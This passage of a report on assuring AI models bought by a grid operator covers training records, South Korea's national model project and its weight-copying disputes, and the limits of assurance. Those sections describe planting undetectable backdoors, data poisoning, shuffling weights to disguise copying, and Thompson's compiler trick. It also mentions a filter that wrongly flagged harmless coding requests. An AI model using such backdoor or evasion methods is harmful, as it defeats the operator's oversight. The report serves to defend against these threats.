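None of these methods shows that the declared data are harmless. If an attacker put 250 poisoned files on a public website and the developer collected them unknowingly, every hash would still match and every rerun would still agree. The operator therefore still has to judge whether the data are safe. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

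For a model that the developer has not yet trained, the operator can ask it to keep these records:

- hashes of the datasets, lodged with a third party before training starts;
- the code, settings, random seeds, software versions and chip types;
- regular checkpoints, including the internal state of the training program, with their hashes lodged as training proceeds;
- the answers and ratings from reinforcement learning, in order;
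- a signed fingerprint of the finished weights.

The contract should also let an auditor choose segments of the training run for the developer to rerun under supervision. The developer can start keeping the necessary records today as ordinary files, though storing a large model's checkpoints is expensive.

The operator can ask for the same files for an existing model, but they are weaker evidence. If the developer deposited nothing with an outsider during training, it could have put together a convincing transcript afterwards. A signed fingerprint is still useful because it stops anyone from swapping the audited weights unnoticed.

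The operator can get much stronger evidence about its supplier's own changes. If the supplier fine-tuned a downloaded model on the operator's old code, the run was probably short enough to repeat in full. The supplier would have to use repeatable settings, and the operator would need the same kind of chips. If the repeated run produces a file with the same fingerprint, the delivered weights are exactly what the declared data and code produce from that download. The operator still can't verify the origin of the downloaded model unless that model's developer released a transcript, as *OPEN-1B* did.

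## Falling back to a model trained from scratch

The grid operator may find that it can't establish which earlier models its download descends from, that the developer won't answer questions about training, and that the licence gives no right to an audit. A model trained from scratch avoids part of this problem, because it can't inherit a fault from an earlier model's weights. The operator can pay a developer to train one, share the cost with other buyers, or look for an existing one whose developer can show how it was made. Paying for a new one also lets the operator require a training transcript from the start.

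### What stays in a new model

Poisoned web pages harm a model trained from scratch just as they harm existing models, because its developers usually collect much the same public text and code as everyone else. Finding 250 poisoned documents in that data is no easier for them.

Other models can still influence a model trained from scratch through the text they write. Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage, a South Korean startup, trained a model with 102 billion weights on about 19.7 trillion tokens. Korean makes up only 0.8% of the indexed web, so Upstage used other models, among other methods, to produce 4.5 trillion of those tokens, or 23%. Random starting weights make subliminal learning less likely, but the new model can still pick up visible errors and habits from the text.

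Software libraries are another route for tampering. Upstage used a public library from Hugging Face to build Solar Open's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Someone who tampered with such a library could alter the training text as the program loaded it, even if the developer's own files were clean.

Insiders also remain a risk, though they are different people. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that Motif Technologies, another Korean startup, trained a large model with fewer than 30 staff. A team of 30 is easier to vet than one of 3,000, but one person in a small team may control the data, the code and the finished model file.

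Training a model from scratch usually doesn't change who supplies the chips. Upstage based its plans for Solar Open on 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs, and Kan and colleagues doubt that Korea, or most other countries, could make competitive chips of its own. Training its own model therefore won't resolve a ministry's concerns about foreign hardware.

A new model can also have new faults. Its developers may have less experience, and it has fewer users to discover its mistakes.

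### South Korea's national model project

South Korea has publicly tested the idea of a model trained from scratch. In June 2025 its government announced a project to develop models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign AI company. Fifteen groups applied to compete, and in August 2025 the science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The state helps the teams with computing power, data and recruitment, and eliminates some about every six months. Kan and colleagues put the project's total budget at about $350 million.

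The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The rules required a model designed and pretrained in Korea, and excluded foreign models that a Korean team had only fine-tuned. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* notes that the guidelines did not explicitly say "from scratch". They also did not specify whether a team could take one part of its model from elsewhere. Both omissions caused problems as soon as the first elimination approached.

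### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Psionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). He had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through the network so that training stays stable. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found 96.8% similarity in some sections.

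Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints. According to Digital Today, he argued that LayerNorm weights are similar in most language models, and that the ones Ko had compared made up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open. That figure is plausible, because Solar Open has 48 layers, and if each has the usual two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights, they total about 393,000 of the model's 102.6 billion weights.

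Kim wasn't justified in concluding that the other 99.9996% of the weights were completely different. Ko hadn't compared those weights, so his figures didn't show whether they were similar or different. Kim also said that only 41% of Solar Open's token vocabulary appeared in the other model's. The other model's vocabulary is smaller, so the shared tokens make up more than half of it. Vocabulary overlap doesn't establish whether weights were copied, because a developer can build its own tokenizer and still copy weights, or borrow a tokenizer and train every weight itself.

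Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before he had checked further. A machine learning researcher at Kakao, another Korean technology company, had also concluded that Solar Open did not come from GLM-4.5-Air. Ten outside experts then reviewed all five teams' training logs for the ministry, and Upstage passed. This is fairly good evidence that Upstage trained the model itself, but weaker than the checks in the previous section would provide, because no published account mentions anyone rerunning part of the training.

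### What a weight comparison can show

Ko measured cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the corresponding weights of two models, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a. The result is 1 for identical lists, but the score for unrelated lists depends on their average. Suppose the values in both lists have mean μ and standard deviation σ, with no connection between the lists. Then aᵢbᵢ averages μ², while aᵢ² averages μ² + σ², so

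cos ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1, and training moves them up or down. If the weights in two unrelated models scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, their similarity is 1/(1 + 0.0324), or about 0.97. Ko's 96.8% is therefore weak evidence, because two independent models could easily be that similar.

Most other weights in a network scatter around zero. With μ = 0, unrelated lists score close to 0, and chance alone shifts the score by about 1/√n for n weights, which is 0.001 for a million. In a second Korean comparison, analysts examined weights of this kind and found a similarity of 99.5% between the vision encoder in Naver's model and the one in Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns pictures into numbers the main model can use. A score that high across a whole encoder points to copying, and Naver acknowledged that it had used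 Alibaba's weights.

Copying remains visible even after a good deal of further training. If training adds an unrelated change r times as large as the copied weights, the similarity becomes

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + r²)

A score of 99.5% corresponds to r ≈ 0.1. Even if the change were as large as the original weights, the score would still be 71%, far higher than would be expected by chance.

An investigator can avoid Ko's mistake by subtracting each list's average from its values before comparing the lists. This gives the Pearson correlation, which is close to 0 for unrelated LayerNorm weights too. Comparing a third model that nobody suspects also helps. If that model is just as similar, the resemblance is ordinary.

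A low similarity score is much weaker evidence of independence. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so someone can shuffle them, adjust the next layer to match, and get a model that gives the same answers but scores near 0 in a simple comparison. Investigators can try to undo the shuffle by matching similar units, but more elaborate disguises exist. Distillation doesn't show up either, because it copies no weights. A developer that wants to prove independence therefore needs training records as well.

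### The exclusion of Naver

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because of the encoder, although Naver had passed the performance tests. NC AI was eliminated for failing those tests. The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that a team using an existing open model should have completely reset its weights and rebuilt them with its own data (*Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, The Korea Times).

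Naver had compared the encoder to an optic nerve attached to a brain that Naver had built itself. It said it already had comparable technology and could switch to it later. But The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. The article, published a week before the decision, also quotes a ministry official who said there were no specific criteria for "from scratch". According to Kan and colleagues, the government settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Teams could borrow a foreign architecture, but they had to train every component, even an auxiliary one, from newly initialised weights.

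That was hard on Naver, but the rule makes sense for assurance. Suppose the grid operator uses a model to find cracked insulators in drone photographs. If someone has tampered with the encoder so that a certain mark in the picture hides the crack, the main model never receives any sign of the crack, so training it from scratch doesn't help.

Critics also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of borrowing code from Chinese companies to run their models. Borrowing code matters less than borrowing an encoder's weights, because reviewers can read and replace the code but can't find a backdoor by reading the weights.

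Korean academics disagree about whether this is the right test. Digital Today quotes Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University, who thought the exclusion was predictable because the project is meant to supply AI for core national infrastructure. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University would rather focus on who has the right to modify and run the model. If Korea has that control, he sees no need to insist on training from scratch.

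The two professors worry about different dangers. A permissive licence protects against a foreign company withdrawing its model or changing its terms, but not against a fault already in the weights. An operator worried only about losing access could accept Naver's model, but one worried about tampering should reject it until Naver has replaced the encoder and retrained the parts that learned from it.

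### Where the Korean project stands

Motif took the vacant place in the second round but was eliminated by August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry gave benchmarks only 40 of 100 points, with 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif did worse on usability and applicability. Kan and colleagues call the result baffling and point out that the users knew whose model they were testing.

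By the end of September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). It decided to go ahead, and the ministry expects to choose two of the remaining three teams in February 2027. In March it plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for more advanced models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

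The government planned to launch three public AI services on 15 December 2026. The science minister said they had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* relays doubts about this figure because the ministry had not disclosed which services it compared or how. Korean models must handle at least 80% of each service's use, and at least 50% must come from models the groups themselves designed and trained in Korea. Foreign models can handle some of the rest, so a service's performance doesn't show how good the Korean models are.

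### Japanese models with Chinese ancestors

A buyer can't judge a model's lineage from its name or from government support. In March 2026 the internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with about 700 billion weights. Rakuten said it had built on a model from the open-source community but didn't name that model. A Japanese state programme called GENIAC paid part of the training cost, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026).

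Users soon found a reference to DeepSeek V3 in the model's configuration file. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, which relies on Chinese press reports, says that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence notice and added it after complaints. DeepSeek's licence allows this kind of reuse, and Rakuten's description was true but incomplete. But an operator that replaced DeepSeek's model with Rakuten's over a suspected backdoor could have kept the backdoor.

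Other Japanese developers have been more open. ABEJA, which also took part in GENIAC, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen and put "Qwen" in the model's name. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup that works with the Japanese government, says it built its Namazu models on DeepSeek V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

A buyer can't infer a model's lineage from the company's history either, and has to ask about each model separately. Upstage's earlier SOLAR 10.7B, from 2023, started from the weights of Mistral 7B, whose French developer disclosed nothing about its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*. Buyers will face the same question with Noetra, a Japanese project to develop a domestic model for text, images and other data. The project plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, as reported by Hsiao (2026) in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches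 multimodal AI project*.

### What it costs

A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in pretraining is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The network needs about two operations per weight to process a token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

This makes it possible to estimate the cost of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The best-known recent ones are Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. The estimates below assume that each GPU completes 400 trillion operations a second and costs $4 an hour.

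| Model | Weights (used per token) | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion (all) | About 6 trillion | 0.8 million, estimated | $3 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 4.4 million, estimated | $18 million |
| Solar Open | 102 billion (12 billion) | About 20 trillion | 1 million, from Upstage's plan | $4 million |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion (15 billion) | About 12 trillion | 2 million, as reported | $8 million |
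| Motif 3 | – | – | – | $15 million, with experiments |

The estimates may well be too low. The rule gives about 0.75 million GPU-hours for Solar Open 2, but Upstage reports 2 million. None of the costs includes staff or data, and only the Motif 3 figure, which comes from Kan and colleagues, includes failed experiments. In the first round alone, the Korean government spent about $45 million on data. Still, a group of large utilities could afford the computing for a model like these, and so could most governments.

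The loss of performance is harder to accept. On 2 December 2026 the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index, according to ITHome, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66 and Amazon's first open-weight model scored 38. The new scores aren't comparable with those from August, and a model with a fifth of the points isn't necessarily a fifth as useful. But the gap is very large, and on this measure the Korean models are far below the 95% target. Olmo 3 and Apertus were also well behind the best commercial models when they came out in 2025.

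LG reports better results for K-EXAONE 2.5, which it released in November. The model scored 74.6 on a test of workplace automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). On a software development test, which matters more to the grid operator, it scored 59.2, against 64.0 for GLM-5.3. 이 (2026) cautions in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG ran these tests itself and chose one of DeepSeek's lighter models for the comparison.

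Weaker performance can itself be a security problem. Suppose the operator replaces a model that has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor with a clean one that introduces accidental flaws twice as often. Attackers can exploit accidental flaws too, so the operator may end up worse off. The operator should run the same tests on both models before deciding.

### Cheaper ways to get most of the benefit

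An operator that distrusts only one component can replace it. Naver could have replaced Alibaba's encoder with its own and kept most of the model. It would then have had to train the main model further, because that model had learned to use the old encoder's outputs. A tampered encoder could also have influenced what the main model learned, and replacing the encoder wouldn't undo that. Replacement works best when the component is new to the system or does a narrow job.

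A developer can also continue training from a checkpoint that the operator trusts. Fully open models are good candidates because anyone can examine their data and intermediate weights. Training Olmo 3 32B on another 100 billion tokens of vetted code would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $53,000 at the same prices, which is less than 2% of the estimated cost of training it from scratch. The operator would have to accept any faults already in Olmo, but could look for them in the published data and weights.

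Starting from an untrusted model is cheaper still and often gives better performance, but it doesn't remove the original doubt about that model. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that one of Sakana's base models refused 72% of politically sensitive questions and that further training cut this to nearly zero. Sakana could measure those refusals because it knew which questions to ask. A backdoor with an unknown trigger might survive the same training undetected.

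For many jobs a smaller specialised model is the best choice. An operator that wants to predict transformer failures doesn't need a general-purpose model and can train a specialised one on its own temperature and vibration records. It knows where each record came from and can retrain the model in hours. The model can still be wrong, and an attacker could falsify the sensor readings. It also can't replace the coding model, but the operator could limit a modest open model to simple coding tasks and have programmers do the rest.

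### When access disappears overnight

An operator can need a fallback even if it fully trusts its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

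The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and that weaker models could do the same things. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after customers had gone without it for 19 days.

The restored service also differed from the old one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 for such work needed to test it again.

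The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. Nobody needed a model trained from scratch to get through those 19 days, because Anthropic's other models kept working, as did any open-weight model a customer had already downloaded. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a second American supplier might have been less reliable than it looked.

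| What goes wrong | A fallback that helps | A fallback that may fail too |
|---|---|---|
| A government cuts off a hosted model | Weights already on the operator's own servers | Another new hosted model under the same government |
| The developer withdraws or changes the model | Downloaded weights with a suitable licence | A product that calls the same model under another name |
| Someone finds a backdoor in the weights | A model with a different lineage | A fine-tuned version of the same model |
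| Someone finds poisoned pages in common web data | A model trained on vetted data | Any model trained on the same pages |

Kan and colleagues go further and argue that only a model you pretrain yourself, on your own GPUs, fully removes the dependence. They point out that licences are getting stricter and that a developer that releases its weights today may stop. Both are good reasons not to count on future releases. But an operator with the weights on its servers and a licence that can't be revoked can keep using the model it has, even if better ones appear elsewhere.

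### Keeping the fallback ready

Training a model takes months, so an operator that starts after losing access will probably be too late. Even installing a downloaded one takes time. A team that needed two weeks to get it working would have been only five days ahead of Fable 5's return. The operator should therefore prepare the following in advance:

- the fallback's weights, software and licence, stored on its own servers with digital fingerprints;
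- enough hardware to run it, which for Solar Open 2 means at least four of Nvidia's H200 GPUs;
- instructions and connections to other software that work with both models;
- its own test tasks and training examples, in a form that doesn't depend on the first supplier;
- at least two people who know how to run and retrain the fallback;
- a written rule about who can order the switch, and on what grounds.

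The operator should then practise switching to the fallback. Once every few months, it can send all its routine work there for a day and count the failures and the hours until everything runs normally. A drill will expose undocumented problems, such as an expired password or a programmer who no longer remembers how to work without the better model. Continuously sending 5% of the work to the fallback helps keep staff in practice, but it doesn't show whether the hardware can handle the full workload.

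The operator also has to keep the fallback up to date and retest it after each change. An old model's training data may not cover newly discovered security flaws or recent versions of a programming language. If the budget doesn't cover this upkeep, a smaller fallback that handles only the essential tasks is better. The operator should also keep a manual procedure for when neither model is fit to use.

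*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. An operator that uses an American model and already records its users' nationality could be better able to keep access for some of its staff if an order covers only foreigners and the supplier can apply it selectively.

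### Do national models waste money?

Critics of national projects say that governments are paying to repeat what others have already done. In an opinion piece for The Korea Herald, Yoo Choon-sik argues that basic language models are becoming a commodity, and that by the time Korea has its own, the leading companies will have moved on to systems that combine models with tools and memory. Seong-yeop Lee, who had approved of Naver's exclusion, now doubts that the project should continue, because companies and public bodies will prefer a more advanced model if the new programme produces one.

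Yoo replies that a country without control over the underlying model has to accept someone else's licence terms and priorities. A national model gives it options, though they are worth little if nobody uses the model. The benchmark scores support the critics, but the low cost of Motif 3 supports Yoo's reply, and so does the Fable 5 suspension, which cut off both foreign and American customers without warning.

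A national model is poor value if the aim is to match the best commercial ones. It can be worth having as a backup for a few essential services even if it is much weaker, just as a hospital's emergency generator doesn't have to power the whole building. But a country that only wants to protect itself against losing access to commercial models can download a good open-weight model and maintain it for far less than it would spend training its own.

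The additional money is justified mainly where tampering is a serious concern, and in those cases good training records matter more than a few points on a benchmark. The Korean ministry already has experts examine training logs. It could also require the finalists to keep the records described in the previous section and let a verifier rerun parts of the training. A grid operator would then have some assurance against tampering, which an Intelligence Index score can't provide, as a reason to choose the national model.

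## Whether assurance can be complete

Even if the grid operator pays for a coding model trained from scratch and has a verifier rerun parts of the training, some doubt remains about how the model will behave. Whether more checking could remove that doubt depends on what the operator wants to claim.

### Complete and sufficient assurance

Assurance is complete if the evidence rules out every way the claim could be false. It is sufficient if the remaining doubt is small enough given the harm a failure could do in the intended use. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one use but not for another.

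Some narrow claims can be assured almost completely. For example, an operator can check that the weights in service are bit-for-bit the ones its auditor examined by comparing their hashes under SHA-256, a common hash function. A dishonest developer could try to prepare two files with the same hash, one for the auditor and one for delivery. The best publicly known method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. The remaining doubt is whether someone knows an unpublished flaw in SHA-256 or has tampered with the computer that makes the comparison.

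The claim "this model will never betray us" covers every input the model will ever receive, and nobody has defined "betray" precisely enough to check it.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The file in service is the audited one | Matching hashes | An unknown flaw in the hash function; a compromised computer |
| The weights came from the declared data and code | A full rerun that produces identical weights | Whether the data were harmless |
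| The model writes exploitable code in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 clean trials on varied tasks | Rare triggers; tasks unlike the tested ones |
| The model will never act against the operator | Nothing that covers every case | Any behaviour the checks did not reach |

The operator cares most about the last claim, but can come close to proving only the first.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

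A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in some classifiers that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer has to assume it might contain a backdoor.

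The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from auditors with full access covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. A second proof covers any classifier, but only against testers who can't see the weights. Neither proof establishes whether a developer could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, or shows that anyone has tried.

In the full-access proof, the dishonest developer uses the declared data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers used in training. A buyer could block this by supplying those numbers or by having several parties generate them together. The training seed described earlier, which ties the starting weights to the data, has a similar effect. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that these measures suit a buyer who knows exactly what training it wants and only needs someone else's computers. Most buyers of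 language models also rely on the developer to design the training.

Some of these backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change an input to trigger it. An attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger change.

An attacker who can tamper only with the training data is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who teach a model a secret trigger rule through labelled examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, an auditor who knows the training method and has as many examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and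 found that the attacker and the auditor both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result offers some reassurance to an operator worried about poisoned web pages, but the auditor needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding them may be the hardest part. The result also applies to recovering the trigger rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly.

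### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not have to find a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

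(x + u) + (y − u)

in three steps. The u cancels out, so the answer is still x + y. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with a new u each time and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 1% of the time. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

Similarly, a wrapper can query a suspect model on random inputs instead of the one an attacker may have chosen, then work out the answer to the original input from the model's outputs. The random inputs are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The 2024 paper proves that this works where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no questions, such as those a shallow decision tree can answer. The method only needs to query the model, and its unproven assumptions are about the task rather than the model.

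The method might suit a model that predicts an electrical transformer's temperature from its load and the weather, if the relationship is close to linear. But nobody has a formula that links a request for a login page to secure code, or a way to combine the code for random other requests into the right login page. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Even where the method works, it produces the answers of an ordinary clean model, which can still be wrong.

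The 2024 paper on removal compares its approach with work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who found the same year that defence against backdoors is possible in some cases but not others. In their work, the attacker chooses the task, but the input to be attacked is selected at random. In the removal paper, the attacker chooses the input, which is closer to the operator's problem because a saboteur would choose when and where to strike.

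### Can the auditor trust its tools?

An auditor also has to trust the tools it uses to check the model. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly this can go wrong in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, which translates source code into the machine code a computer runs. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, and Thompson described how to exploit this:

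1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile and install this version, then restore the original source code.

From then on, anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source code with the installed compiler gets another tampered compiler. Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the tampering.

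AI auditors depend on chips, operating systems, hashing programs and the software that reads a model's activations. They also increasingly rely on other AI models. METR and Redwood Research, for example, used agents to read much of the evidence on the Hugging Face attack. An agent derived from the same earlier model as the audited model could have the same hidden fault.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a reply to Thompson in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose a programmer suspects compiler A but has its source code:

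1. The programmer compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting compiler, B, does what the source code says, although its machine code differs from A's.
2. The programmer compiles A's source code again, this time with B, to get C.
3. The programmer compares C with A. If A is an honest product of its own source code, the two are identical bit for bit.

If A contains Thompson's trick, the comparison exposes it unless T contains a matching trick. T can have other faults. The programmer can also repeat the test with more compilers, so an attacker would have to tamper with all of them. The method requires repeatable compilation. Wheeler showed that it works on GCC, a widely used compiler.

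Training turns data and code into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. The operator could therefore have an independent team retrain the model on different chips with different software, then compare the two sets of weights. The exact reruns in the OPEN-1B project suggest that this is feasible for small models. For large models, it would cost at least as much as the original training.

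Getting the same weights from two training runs would also prove less than success in Wheeler's test, which shows that a compiler matches source code people can inspect. A match between the runs would show only that the weights correspond to the training data. There is too much of that data for people to read, so poisoned data would pass unnoticed.

Models that write training data for their successors resemble Thompson's trick even more closely. As in subliminal learning, a trait can pass from one generation to the next without appearing in any text a person could read. The operator could have an unrelated model write the data instead, in the role of compiler T. But that model would write different text, so the weights trained on it would differ even if neither model passed on a hidden trait. The operator could then compare only the behavior of the two trained models, and that comparison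 has all the limits of testing.

### The limits of formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every permitted input, including those no tester would think to try. A proof that covered the whole model would therefore avoid the main weakness of the zero-failure bound. But such a proof needs a system simple enough to analyse and a specification that covers everything that matters.

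Researchers have verified some important conventional software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

Proofs about neural networks have covered much narrower claims. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues examined networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with about 13,000 weights. They checked the networks against rules such as advising a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Their tool proved that some rules held, found inputs that broke others and ran out of time on the rest.

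Later tools can handle larger networks. A 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the task was only to prove that slight changes to particular pictures would not change the labels it gave them. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. Qwen3.5-397B has about 30 million times as many weights as one of the collision-avoidance networks.

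Better tools may narrow that gap, but someone still has to write the specification. The grid operator's coding model must not write exploitable code, mislead programmers about what the code does, put a password in a comment or weaken a test so that a flaw gets through. The proof covers only the requirements the operator has listed, and the operator would think of another to add after each incident. Even "exploitable" is hard to specify, because it depends on where the program will run and what access an attacker has.

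A more practical approach is to verify what the model produces. The operator could write a specification for the login routine, for example that nobody can open a session without valid credentials. The model would have to supply a proof along with its code, and the operator would accept the code only if a small, well-tested proof checker confirmed the proof. The model's hidden aims would then not matter for that property. Thompson's problem remains, but experts can read the few thousand lines of a proof checker, which they can't do with a model. This approach doesn't work for advice about a transformer fault, because there is no specification of good advice to prove it against.

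### The British centre that inspected Huawei

Britain has years of experience inspecting products from a supplier it did not fully trust. The Chinese company Huawei sold equipment for British telephone and internet networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and gave it source code to inspect. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, decided which products HCSEC examined.

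The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) says the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. That year they evaluated 42 products and four larger network installations. A Huawei executive was deputy chair of the centre's oversight board, but the head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired it, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year.

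The board overseeing Huawei's evaluation centre became less confident over time. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it was satisfied that the risks to national security had been sufficiently dealt with. Two years later it offered only "limited assurance" because of problems in Huawei's engineering, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. It reached the same verdict on the long-term risks in 2019, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), and again in 2020. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board welcomed repairs to specific faults but found no overall improvement in quality.

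The centre had lasting difficulty showing that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. The usual method is to compile the source code and compare the result with the shipped software, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly for that. Converge Digest quotes the overseers' finding that the process had "no end-to-end integrity" and that some of its tools were non-deterministic, meaning they could give different results from the same input. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the NCSC wanted repeatable builds for every product used in the UK.

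By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, its staff had matched eight product builds to their source code, each as a special project. Huawei then promised to make such matching possible for all officially released network products sold in the UK from December 2020. In 2019 the four British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, which added to the work because the centre had to analyse each one.

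The centre found many ordinary security flaws, including default passwords and memory errors that attackers could reach from outside. When Huawei repaired one set of critical flaws, it introduced another major one. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. It could offer only limited assurance, and only because the centre's work had given it a fairly good understanding of the faults. It had no evidence that Huawei would make lasting improvements to its engineering.

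Even this arrangement didn't give the inspectors everything they needed. In 2020 a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine, and Huawei delivered six of the nine pieces of hardware requested late, though the overseers concluded that the delays had not harmed the work. American sanctions then led Huawei to replace American components, which gave the centre more hardware to analyse. The sanctions also led the NCSC to advise operators in July 2020 to stop buying certain products, because it feared it could no longer assure them properly.

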